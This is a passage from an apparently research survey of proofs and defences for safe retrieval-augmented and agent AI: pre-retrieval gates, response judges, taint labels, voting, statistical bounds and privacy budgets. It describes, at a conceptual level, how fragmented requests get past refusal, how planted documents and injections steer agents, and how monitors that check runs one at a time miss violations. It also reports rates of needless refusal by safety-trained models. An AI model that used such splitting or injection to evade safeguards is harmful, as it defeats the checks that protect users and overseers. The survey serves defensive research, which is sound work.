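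*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) proves a composition theorem for methods that disguise the weights of a model stored on a user's device. Applying two methods in succession still gives correct results, and their overheads add. The security result requires a simulator that can turn what an attacker sees of one method into what the attacker would see of both. Given such a simulator, any successful attack on the combination also yields an attack on each method alone. *MAGIQ* (2026) uses universal composability (UC) and ideal functionalities to analyse a whole system for governing groups of AI agents. This kind of proof shows that a protocol matches its specification, but not that the agents' answers are harmless.

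*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) is the closest of these approaches to retrieval. Its structure is similar to UC's, though it doesn't use UC. It studies agents that fix a plan before reading any untrusted text, and compares each one with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in that text. The real agent is secure if anything an attacker can learn from it could also be learned from the reference agent by sending suitable content.

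Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, this doesn't count as a leak, because an honest request would have produced the same message. It would be a leak if the email made the assistant include a password reset code.

Dongol proves that any such plan is secure if every tool an injected instruction could call is removed by the first untrusted read and stays unavailable for the rest of the run. The proof covers every model whose injected actions are single calls on a schedule fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. It applies to an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing, and it was checked in Isabelle/HOL. However, it covers leaks but not harmful answers, and it excludes search engines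 run by the attacker and agents whose model chooses every call. It therefore doesn't cover a typical searching agent.

A reference could still be useful for refusal. If the reference is the same model without documents, the system fails only when it gives harmful help that the reference would have refused. This is the weaker form of invariance, and it doesn't require proof that the model is harmless to begin with. Dongol can compare two agents by checking whether the attacker receives the same messages, but comparing refusals again requires a judgement about harm.

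*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that AI agents have no counterpart to universal composability (UC) yet. It lists three missing pieces: a formal language for behaviour and security properties, a model of what attackers can do, and composition theorems. Researchers can already supply versions of all three for tasks such as keeping data from a server or blocking certain tools. For harmless answering, the main obstacle is the lack of a formal definition of harmlessness. This problem partly remains even for a help desk that may send only 200 approved replies. An engineer can guarantee that every reply is on the list, whatever the documents contain, but an approved reply such as "Yes, that is safe to mix" could still be the wrong answer to a question about cleaning products.

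## Harm that appears only when harmless pieces are combined

A museum's files might include one page with the night guard's break times and another about a broken alarm on a side door. Neither page would help a burglar much, but together they are enough to plan a break-in. A system that retrieves both could therefore give harmful help even though each page is harmless. Here the danger comes from combining parts that really are safe, whereas most of the models in the earlier experiments failed because nobody had established that they would refuse when given documents.

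### Two safe sets and one rule

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a database, and by rules for how capabilities produce new ones. A rule $(S, \{v\})$ adds the capability *v* once the system has every capability in the set *S*. The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains everything the system can eventually reach. To compute it, we apply the rules repeatedly:

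$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{v : (S, \{v\}) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\}$$

We stop when a step adds nothing new. If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, *A* is safe when cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*.

Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, and the single rule $(\{u_1, u_2\}, \{f\})$.

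| Starting set | First step | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{u_1\}$ | Adds nothing, since $u_2$ is missing | $\{u_1\}$ | Yes |
| $\{u_2\}$ | Adds nothing, since $u_1$ is missing | $\{u_2\}$ | Yes |
| $\{u_1, u_2\}$ | Adds *f* | $\{u_1, u_2, f\}$ | No |

In the museum, $u_1$ would be the break times, $u_2$ the broken alarm and *f* a workable plan for a burglary.

The failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, we could trace any reachable harmful capability back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. Whichever of the two original sets contained that starting capability would already have been unsafe.

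Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The rules are Horn clauses, statements of the form "if all of these hold, then so does that", and logicians knew how to compute their consequences by 1976. Security researchers have also known for decades that attackers can do harm by combining permissions that are harmless on their own. Spera claims only to be the first to prove the result formally for the capabilities of AI agents. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple part of Datalog, a long-established database query language.

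Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a patent pending on the method, so the paper's broader claims deserve some scrutiny. Better component design can fix the failure in the example, contrary to one of these claims, because no combination of components will reach *f* if no component may have $u_1$. The museum could likewise remove the alarm report from the collection, though the caretaker might need it. The theorem rules out a component check that accepts every safe set and rejects every unsafe one, but a stricter check can still guarantee safety by rejecting some safe sets as well.

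An unsafe set of capabilities is minimal if removing any one of them would make it safe. We can check this by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each capability left out in turn. Spera's own algorithm does each of these computations quickly, which contradicts the claim that deciding minimality is computationally intractable. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because there can be exponentially many.

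The framework also fits language models imperfectly because it covers what a system can do but does not account for refusal. A chat model has usually learned some dangerous facts in pre-training, so *f* is already within its reach before it receives any documents, and only refusal keeps it from using those facts. The theorem is more relevant to information the model lacks, such as a museum's private files.

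Adding a capability in this framework can never make a system safer, but adding documents to a prompt sometimes does. Random articles led to the safest responses in all five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested.

### Certifying agents one at a time

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider groups of agents that can send each other messages. At each step, an agent reads its context and then either runs a program, sends a number to another agent, or stops. A group is unsafe if any member ever runs a dangerous program *q*.

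No certificate for individual agents can identify exactly the safe pairs. That is, there is no set *C* of agents such that a pair is safe on all inputs if and only if both agents belong to *C*. The proof uses two kinds of agent. The sender $\alpha_k$ sends the number *k* and stops. The receiver $\beta_k$ runs the program *q* if it receives *k*, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because the sender never runs a program and the receiver never gets a message. A sender and a receiver are unsafe together only if their numbers match.

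Suppose that *C* exists. Then:

1. The pair $(\alpha_1, \beta_2)$ is safe, so *C* contains $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2$.
2. The pair $(\alpha_2, \beta_1)$ is safe, so *C* contains $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$.
3. Since *C* contains both $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$, the pair $(\alpha_1, \beta_1)$ should be safe. But their numbers match, so it is unsafe, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that agents can exchange messages, that the certifier judges each agent without knowing its partner, and that the certifier must accept every safe pair. Dropping the last assumption makes a guarantee possible, because the certifier could then reject every agent that would run *q* in some context, and no group of approved agents would run it.

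The same argument applies to separate lists of approved documents and approved models. Suppose document *k* is harmless by itself, and model *k* gives harmful help only when it receives document *k*. With 100 documents and 100 models, 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs are safe. To exclude the 100 dangerous pairs, the two lists must have no number in common. An operator can then allow at most 2,500 pairs, by approving 50 documents and the 50 models with other numbers. Excluding every dangerous pair this way also excludes about three quarters of the safe ones.

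The receivers in this proof were safe alone only because nobody had sent them a message, just as the chat models in the retrieval experiments had refused harmful questions when their prompts contained no documents. Testing a receiver with enough different messages would reveal the problem.

Another of Franco and Gershenson's constructions comes closer to a true loss of safety. No agent runs a dangerous program in any context, but one agent passes its output to another, and the two programs together do what *q* does. For example, the first program could turn a number *x* into 2*x* + 1, and the second could recover *x* and do what *q* would have done with it. A monitor that checks only one agent would allow its program, even if the monitor could recognise *q* perfectly.

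However, this works partly because Franco and Gershenson count a program as equivalent to *q* only if it behaves the same way on every input. The second program does all the harmful work and merely takes its input in a disguised form, so a broader definition of danger would include it. The pair of programs that split a secret number doesn't have this weakness, since neither output reveals anything on its own.

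### Refusing an aim that the model has to infer

A language model that receives all the pieces in one prompt could in principle notice what they add up to and refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole request. In three others, it contained two, three or four pieces, none of which stated the full request. Every prompt ended with the same neutral user question. The researchers presented the pieces alone or scattered them through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens from unrelated books.

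A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a response as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fulfilled the harmful request, so partial help counted as safe. The table gives the average unsafe-response rates.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Two pieces that complete each other | 40% | 54% | 55% |
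| Three pieces, to be read in sequence | 46% | 57% | 59% |
| Four pieces with an unstated link | 48% | 60% | 60% |

Most of the increase came from simply having to infer the aim. Making the inference more complicated added at most 8 percentage points, and surrounding the pieces with a long text added about 13 points on average.

The models differed widely. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded unsafely to 18–25% of the requests it had to infer, and Gemini 3 Flash to 86–98%. Gemini 3 Flash also fulfilled 45% of the requests stated in full at that length, so the need to infer requests does not fully explain its failures. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

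A model that couldn't work out the aim would look safe in this test. To check for this, Fu and colleagues gave one model, GPT-oss-20b, harmless aims in the same fragmented forms. At 64,000 tokens it worked out at least 95% of them, but it gave unsafe responses to only 47% to 60% of the harmful ones. So it probably didn't respond safely because it had failed to put the pieces together.

Letting a model reason for longer reduced unsafe responses. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's unsafe-response rate was 88% at the lowest reasoning setting and 37% at the highest. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests that longer reasoning helps the model recognise harm. At 16,000 tokens, it combined the pieces but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at the lowest setting and 13.0% at the highest.

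Safety training helped too, but it also made the model refuse many harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions that other researchers had trained for safety with the SafePATH and STAR-1 methods. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Version | Unsafe, stated in full | Unsafe, inferred | Needless refusals |
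|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 65.8% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45.0% | 36.4% |

Both versions refused every request stated in full, but they still fulfilled many requests that they had to infer, and they refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. An operator who tested only fully stated requests would think the problem was solved.

This benchmark is an imperfect case of harmless parts forming a harmful whole. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that single pieces may still hint at harm. The pieces also conveyed only what someone wanted, so the model had to supply the method. The results therefore show that refusal often fails when a request takes an unfamiliar form, but they don't measure how often harmless facts from several documents add up to a dangerous method.

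### The limit on checking runs one at a time

The example of Refuser, Answerer and Hybrid showed that checking runs one at a time can't establish that refusal is invariant. More generally, a monitor that examines each run separately and never flags an acceptable one can't detect any violation that lies only in the difference between runs.

Let **H** be a 2-safety property, such as invariance of refusal, that any system with only one possible run satisfies. In symbols,

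$$\{t\} \in \mathbf{H} \quad \text{for every run } t$$

Every run is therefore acceptable by itself, so if the monitor never flags an acceptable run, it never flags any run. When a system violates **H** through the runs $t_1$ and $t_2$, the monitor passes each one. A more capable monitor wouldn't help, because either run could also have come from a system that satisfies **H**. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for monitors that authorise the actions of AI agents.

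An operator can get around the limit by comparing runs or by tolerating false alarms. False alarms are easy to tolerate when the answer itself is harmful. A monitor that flags all harmful answers will flag some that the model would also have given without documents. These are technically false alarms, because the answers don't violate invariance, but no operator would object to flagging them.

The limit matters more when no single output is harmful, as with the payroll program whose notices depended on secret salaries. To catch every violation, a monitor would then have to block many acceptable outputs.

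### How often harmless pieces have combined in practice

The worst-case theorems of Spera and of Franco and Gershenson use constructed examples to prove that dangerous combinations exist, but they don't estimate how common such combinations are. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. But this figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary. It doesn't measure how many of them led to harm.

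Because retrievers look for passages on the same subject, they are more likely to return two pieces of a dangerous method together than random selection, which would almost never do so. Agents that run several searches also collect more passages, which increases the number of possible combinations. Five passages contain 10 pairs, while the 50 that an agent might gather in ten searches contain 1,225. An agent that has found one piece may also search for the missing one.

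The clearest examples so far concern privacy. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) introduces 1,000 constructed cases in which no single tool result supports a sensitive conclusion, but two or more together do. In one, an agent combines several records, including a search about non-compete agreements, and infers that an employee may want to join a competitor. It then includes that inference in a report to the employee's manager.

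An agent's search queries can also reveal a secret when someone reads them together. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both private company documents and the web. Another model saw only the web queries and tried to infer private facts. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic in 2020, and its next query, on another subject, contains the figure 15%. An observer can guess that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

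Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, leaked private information in 34.0% of test tasks. Training it only to complete the tasks raised the rate to 51.8%, while training that also penalised leaks lowered it to 6.5%. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks and also counted cases in which a single query gave the information away, so these rates don't show how often queries combine to reveal secrets in ordinary use.

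No published study appears to have counted how often ordinary retrieval returns harmless documents that together help someone do harm. An and colleagues judged passages individually, so they would have counted a set of five as safe even if the passages described a dangerous method when read together. Some of the roughly 418 unsafe responses that Llama-3-8B gave with sets judged safe could have come from such combinations, but nobody knows how many. A single passage was enough to make models noticeably less safe, so many failures probably don't require a combination.

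RAG-Safety-Bench leaves the question open too, because none of its four conditions separates harm that needs several articles from harm that needs only one.

Researchers could estimate the frequency by repeating those 418 questions with each of the five passages alone, which would take 2,090 runs, or more if they sampled several responses each time. They would look for cases in which the model gave harmful help with all five passages together but not with any single one. They would then have to check whether the harmful details came from at least two passages, since more on-topic text can also make a model less likely to refuse.

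## Designs whose guarantee holds whatever is retrieved

An operator can build a retrieval system so that retrieved documents cannot affect a particular decision, or can change it only by a limited amount. Unlike safety training and safety prompts, such a design comes with a short proof that this holds for every set of documents, including untested ones.

### Deciding whether to refuse before retrieving anything

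The simplest design puts a classifier in front of the retriever. The classifier takes only the user's question as input. If it labels the question harmful, the system sends a fixed refusal without searching. Otherwise, the system retrieves documents and answers as usual.

Let $g(q)$ be the probability that the gate lets question *q* through, and let *d* be the average of $g(q)$ over the harmful test questions, which is the share that the gate misses. For any instruction and any documents,

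$$U_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \in T} g(q)\,h(i, D_q, q) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q \in T} g(q) = d$$

because *h* is a probability and can't exceed 1. The proof assumes nothing about the model, the retriever or the collection. It also covers an agent that searches many times, since the gate acts before the first search.

If *d* is 1%, at most 56 of the 5,592 questions in the Bloomberg test could get harmful answers, however bad the documents were. With documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to about 510 of those questions (9.2%). Testers can measure *d* using only the questions, which they already have. If they found 56 misses in 5,592, the true value of *d* would be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. That estimate applies only to similar questions, and the miss rate is higher for a user who keeps rewording a request until the gate accepts it.

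A gate that never receives the retrieved documents can't change its verdict because of them, which matters a good deal in practice. She et al. gave five judge models 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts. Telling the judges to ignore retrieved text reduced the changes for three of the five, but for four of the five it increased the proportion of changes that went from right to wrong. More reasoning helped GPT-oss-120B by only about half a percentage point.

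The chat model can serve as its own gate. The software first sends it the bare question and stops if the model refuses, which requires an extra model call for each question. Invariance of refusal holds by construction, because the system never answers a question that the bare model has just refused. Only refusals on grounds of harm should stop the search, because without the company's manuals, the model will often decline for lack of information. The miss rate *d* is the share of harmful questions that the bare model doesn't refuse. For Llama-3-8B, that could be well above its 0.3% unsafe-response rate, because some safe responses aren't refusals.

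The bound covers only harmful questions. A visitor could ask the museum's chatbot which repairs are outstanding and when the night guard takes breaks, and a gate would probably let those questions through. "Explain step 4 in more detail" also looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know which document it refers to.

Another gap is that an agent can write a harmful search query while answering an innocent question. The operator can apply the gate to every search query too, but the agent writes those queries after reading documents, so a miss rate measured on users' questions no longer applies.

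Gates also refuse harmless questions. Suppose one question in 1,000 is harmful and the gate wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it would correctly refuse about 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly refuse about 2,000 harmless ones. Documents can sometimes prevent such mistakes, but not if the gate checks only the question. In a test by She and colleagues on 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, adding passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two thirds of those changes were corrections.

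### Checking the response without the documents

An operator can instead check each response before the user sees it. A judge model reads the response together with the question, and if the judge flags the response, the software sends a refusal instead. If the judge never erred, no harmful response could reach a user, whatever documents were retrieved.

Real judges do miss harmful responses. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a bound for a system with a filter before the model and a check after it. In slightly adapted notation, the share of cases that end in a violation is at most

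$$m\,\bigl(a\,p + (1 - a)\,b\bigr)$$

where *a* is the chance that the filter leaves the dangerous text in the prompt, *p* is the chance that the model then acts on it, *b* is the chance that the model produces the forbidden output anyway, and *m* is the chance that the check misses it. With *a* = 20%, *p* = 50%, *b* = 1% and *m* = 5%, the bound is 0.54%.

Alpay and Alpay also distinguish enforcement from annotation. A warning or a pair of delimiters around untrusted text leaves the text in the prompt, so *a* stays at 100% and only the model's behaviour and the final check offer protection. They tested two very small Qwen models and looked for exact marker strings in the output. A program can detect such strings without error, but harmful advice is much harder to detect.

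The bound holds only if *m* is correct for the responses that reach the judge. If Llama-3-8B writes harmful responses to 9.2% of questions and the judge misses 10% of them, about 0.9% get through. But if the retrieved documents lead the model to write calm, encyclopedic prose, and the judge misses 40% of harmful responses in that style, 3.7% get through. A judge that doesn't see the documents always receives the same input for the same question and response, but the documents still affect which responses it has to judge.

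She and colleagues found some indirect evidence that a judge's reliability depends on which model wrote the response. They measured how often judges changed their verdicts when they saw the passages, using responses from eight models. Gemma-7B's responses produced the fewest changes in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most in GPT-oss-20B. This measures instability, and miss rates could follow a different pattern. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five judges on questions but the least stable on responses, so stability on one task isn't a good reason to choose a judge for the other.

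If a gate misses 1% of harmful requests and a second check misses 10%, an operator can't multiply the two rates and promise that only 0.1% will get through. The same requests may get past both, especially if one model does both jobs. The operator can safely promise only the gate's 1% unless testers measure the check's miss rate on harmful requests that have already passed the gate.

The check can also miss harm that lies outside the response. Many systems display their sources beside the answer, so a response could say "Follow the instructions in the second source," which looks harmless to a judge that can't read that source. The design also slows the system down for users, who can't start reading an answer until the model has finished it and the judge has approved it.

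### Tracking where text came from

Software can track where text came from without judging its content. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". Anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Once a program puts an untrusted document into a conversation, everything the model later writes there is untrusted. Sensitive tools, such as one that sends money, can require trusted inputs. A program can also read a document in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, which leaves the original conversation trusted.

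Their main theorem is a form of noninterference that takes probabilities into account. Suppose that the same program runs with two different sets of untrusted documents, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the resulting probabilities of each trusted output. Then there is a single set of probabilities $\omega$, adding up to at most 1, such that

$$\mu_0 \le \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_1 \le \omega$$

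for every trusted output. If the program always finishes, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ each add up to 1, so both must equal $\omega$ and the documents have no effect on trusted outputs at all. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one set and 4% with the other, the two can differ by at most the average, 3 percentage points.

The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips any computation as soon as it becomes untrusted and returns an empty placeholder. Skipping can't stop a program from finishing, so this interpreter produces each trusted output at least as often as the real one. It also never uses the documents' content, so it behaves identically with both sets. Its output probabilities are therefore the $\omega$ that the theorem requires. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and it covers the real interpreter that runs their agents.

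Unlike most older theorems on information flow, this one applies to models that sample their responses, and it allows loops in which an agent keeps searching and writing new code. To protect refusal, a program would ask the model, in a conversation that contains no documents, whether to refuse. The decision stays trusted, so documents can't change the probability of refusal. The gate in front of the retriever is the simplest program of this kind. Labels become more useful in complicated agents, where engineers can easily overlook a path from a document to a decision.

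Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak this way in CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks labels. A program could test a secret and change a flag in only one branch. If the program took the other branch, the flag kept its public label even though its unchanged value revealed the result of the test. LLMbda stops runs in which its own state could leak in this way.

The theorem doesn't cover the answer itself. An answer based on documents has to be labelled untrusted, but the label records only where the text came from. It doesn't stop a user who asks for a guide to escaping the police from receiving one. The theorem also assumes that engineers have labelled every source correctly.

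When a document should influence a trusted decision, LLMbda's "endorse" command can relabel an untrusted value as trusted. If the program first restricts the value to one of eight categories, an attacker who controls the document can pass on at most three bits of information. This is a tight limit for payment details or long instructions, but it offers little protection for refusal, because a single bit is enough to turn "refuse" into "answer".

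The researchers measured how many runs each agent completed on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, with three runs per task. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its security policies off and 18 with them on. Removing the endorse command reduced the LLMbda agent's score from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

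Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. However, in about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have used, so most of those attacks would have failed even without labels.

### Answering from each document separately

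Another way to limit a document's influence is to keep it apart from the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which gives the model one passage or a small group of passages at a time and then combines the answers. If the model reads ten passages one by one, an attacker who controls one passage controls only one of the ten answers.

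The proof is easiest for multiple-choice questions, where the software takes a vote across the passages. If the attacker can plant $k'$ passages and the leading option is ahead by more than $k'$ votes among the others, the planted passages can't change the winner. For example, with one planted passage and a vote of six to three among the other nine, the final count is at worst six to four.

Free text is harder because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. The software extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. Planted passages can only add keywords that were already close to the threshold, so the researchers can list every possible set of keywords and take the worst answer these sets produce.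 On questions about current events, RobustRAG got 71% right without an attack, and for 38% of the questions the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct under attack. Ordinary RAG got 69% right and had no such guarantee.

This guarantee holds whatever an attacker writes in a few of the passages, provided the rest are sound. It offers little against the failures in the Bloomberg test, where nobody had planted anything and any of the five passages could weaken refusal. Suppose each passage alone has a 5% chance of turning a refusal into an answer. If those chances were independent, a majority of the five would do so only about 0.1% of the time. If instead the same questions are vulnerable to every passage on their topic, the rate stays near 5%. The second case is more realistic, because the retriever chose all five passages for being close to the same question.

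An operator could add a sixth answer, which the model gives without any documents, and let that answer override the vote if it is a refusal. The refusal guarantee would then come entirely from the override, which is the same as using the bare model as a gate.

Separate answering does help when harmless facts become harmful in combination. In the museum example, no single prompt would contain both the guard's break times and the broken alarm, and the keyword threshold would probably discard both, since each appears in only one document. The threshold would also discard the answer to any innocent question that depends on a single document or on combining facts from two.

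Later designs are meant to avoid this loss of information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately, but uses those answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model looks for contradictions between the answers. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives that set to the chat model in one prompt.

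If the contradiction checker is perfect and attackers control fewer than half of the documents, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of sound documents. The sound documents never contradict one another, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the documents. Any consistent set that includes a planted document can't include a sound one, so it contains fewer than half.

For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues assume that attackers control at most a fifth of the documents. The chance of keeping a planted document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, but the checker must also meet a stricter condition. It must wrongly report a contradiction between two sound documents less than about 6% of the time when there are 8 sound documents, and less than about 0.6% of the time when there are 80.

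*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters documents without generating separate answers. It measures how much each document shifts another model's internal state, subtracts the shift shared by all the documents, and removes outliers. The method provably keeps only sound documents if planted documents are in the minority and their shifts differ enough from the others.

Both filters protect against false answers from an attacker, but even perfect filtering would not solve the refusal problem. The filters still pass the model several sound, relevant documents in a single prompt, and Llama-3-8B gave most of its unsafe responses under those conditions.

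### Statistical limits on the failure rate

Testers can also treat the whole retrieval system as a black box and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, do this with a sample of *N* questions from the same source as the questions that users will ask. The system answers each one with retrieved documents, and each response gets a risk score from 0 to 1. Let $\hat{R}$ be the average score. If the true average were some higher value $\alpha$, the chance of getting a sample average as low as $\hat{R}$ would be at most

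$$e^{-N\,K(\hat{R},\,\alpha)}, \qquad K(x, y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $\alpha$ gives a limit that is correct at least 95% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the limit would be about 11.6% for a system that gave harmful help on 92 of them and 0.3% for one that never did. Kang and colleagues calculate a second limit from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower.

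The guarantee covers every document that the retriever might return, but only on average, and only if future questions and documents resemble the sample. To relax that assumption, Kang and colleagues prove a version for prompts that change by a known amount. They measure the change by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a distance of at most $\rho$ and a very large sample, the limit becomes

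$$\hat{R} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-\hat{R}) + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{V}$$

where *V* is the variance of the scores. Starting from 9.2%, a distance of 0.1 raises the limit to about 19% and a distance of 0.2 raises it to about 32%.

Such distances are small. If an operator adds a folder of documents and 2% of all prompts then contain material unlike anything in the sample, the distance is already 0.1. At 8% it is 0.2, roughly the point beyond which Kang and colleagues' limits stopped being informative. They knew the exact distance in their tests because they created the changes themselves by reweighting examples, but an operator has no practical way to measure it for ordinary text.

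The formula also confirms that testing a model without documents reveals little about how it behaves with retrieval. No prompt is both a bare question and a question with five passages, so the distance between the two kinds of prompt is 1. The theorem then gives no useful limit, even if the model has passed a million bare questions.

In their experiments, Kang and colleagues scored how far each response differed in wording from a reference answer. The theorem works for any score between 0 and 1, so an operator could use a judge model's verdict on harm instead, though the limit would then apply only to what that judge flags. Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers risk, but only for a single-layer transformer and under assumptions about the retriever's quality. This doesn't conflict with the Bloomberg result, because by "risk" they mean the risk of a wrong answer, not a harmful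 one.

### A budget for each document

Differential privacy was designed to hide whether a particular record is in a database, and it does so by limiting how much any one record can change the output. *Private-RAG (2025)* applies it to retrieval by comparing collections that differ by exactly one document. A system has a budget of $\varepsilon$ if, for any two such collections $D$ and $D'$ and any set *S* of responses,

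$$\Pr[r \in S \mid D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[r \in S \mid D']$$

Let *S* be the harmful responses to a question. Adding one document can then multiply their probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Adding *k* documents one after another gives

$$h(i, D, q) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,h(i, \varnothing, q)$$

This guarantee covers any documents, including hostile ones, and it needs no definition of harm because it holds for every set *S*.

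The increase that An and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B with five documents, from 0.3% to 9.2%, is a factor of about 31. A system with that increase must have a total budget of at least ln 31, or about 3.4, which is roughly 0.7 per document. These figures are only an illustration, because the instruction changed along with the documents and the 3.4 includes its effect. The rates are also averages, and some individual questions must have changed by more than the average factor.

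By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs a total budget of at least 1.2 (from 0.3% to 1.0%) and GPT-4o at least 1.3 (from 3.6% to 12.8%). The two budgets are nearly equal, although GPT-4o gave about 13 times as many unsafe responses with documents. A budget limits only the relative increase, so it guarantees little unless the unsafe response rate is already low without documents.

If a model starts at 0.3%, an operator would need a total budget of about 1.2 to keep it below 1%. That allows 0.24 per document for five documents, but 0.024 for the 50 that a searching agent might collect.

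Existing private systems fall far short of this. *ScoreShield (2026)* describes the usual method, which runs the model separately on each document and then combines the token probabilities with a privacy mechanism. This is separate answering with a proven limit on each document's influence. *Only Pay What You Must Spend (2026)* uses 50 documents at a total privacy budget of 1, and 10 documents at a budget of 100. A small budget needs many documents because each can contribute so little that only what they agree on affects the answer.

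If such a budget of 1 applies to each document, as is common in this research, one document can multiply the probability of harm by at most 2.7. Fifty together could multiply it by $e^{50}$, which is effectively no limit. The method hides the details of individual documents but lets through what many of them share, including the topic when they are all on the same one.

Published budgets are also hard to compare. *From One Query to Many (2026)* points out that a reported budget of 10 can apply to each response, apply to each document over its lifetime, or be spent only once. The per-response budget is the relevant one for safety, and setting it to 10 would allow one document to multiply the chance of harm by about 22,000.

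A budget also limits useful answers as strictly as harmful ones. Suppose a model without documents would give the correct part number from a company's manual one time in 10,000. With a total budget of 1.2, documents could raise this to at most about one in 3,000. A budget small enough to limit harm would therefore make retrieval useless.

An operator could avoid this by applying the budget only to the decision whether to refuse and leaving the text of permitted answers unrestricted. If the model fails to refuse 1% of harmful questions without documents, a total budget of 1.2 would keep the failure rate with documents below about 3.3%. With a budget of zero, the documents can't affect the decision, as with the gate.

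### Which claims the designs support

| Design | Universal harmlessness | Low bare-question rate | Invariance of refusal | Bounded increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that reads only the question | No, because harmless questions can lead to harmful answers | Yes, at most *d* | Yes, for questions that the gate refuses | Yes, at most *d* |
| Check on the response | Only with a perfect check, and only for harm as the check defines it | Yes, if the check's miss rate is low | No, though a perfect check rules out a change from refusal to harmful help | Yes, if the miss rate has a known limit for any documents |
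| Labels on untrusted text | No | No | Yes, if the refusal decision stays trusted and every run finishes | Only as far as refusal prevents harm |
| Separate answers with a vote | No | No | Only against a few planted documents, when the vote isn't close | No |
| Statistical limit | No | Yes, if the sample consists of bare questions | No, because it averages over questions | Yes, for prompts like those in the samples with and without documents |
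| Budget for each document | No | No, it needs a low rate to start from | Approximately, since it limits the drop in refusals | Yes, by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ if the instruction stays the same |
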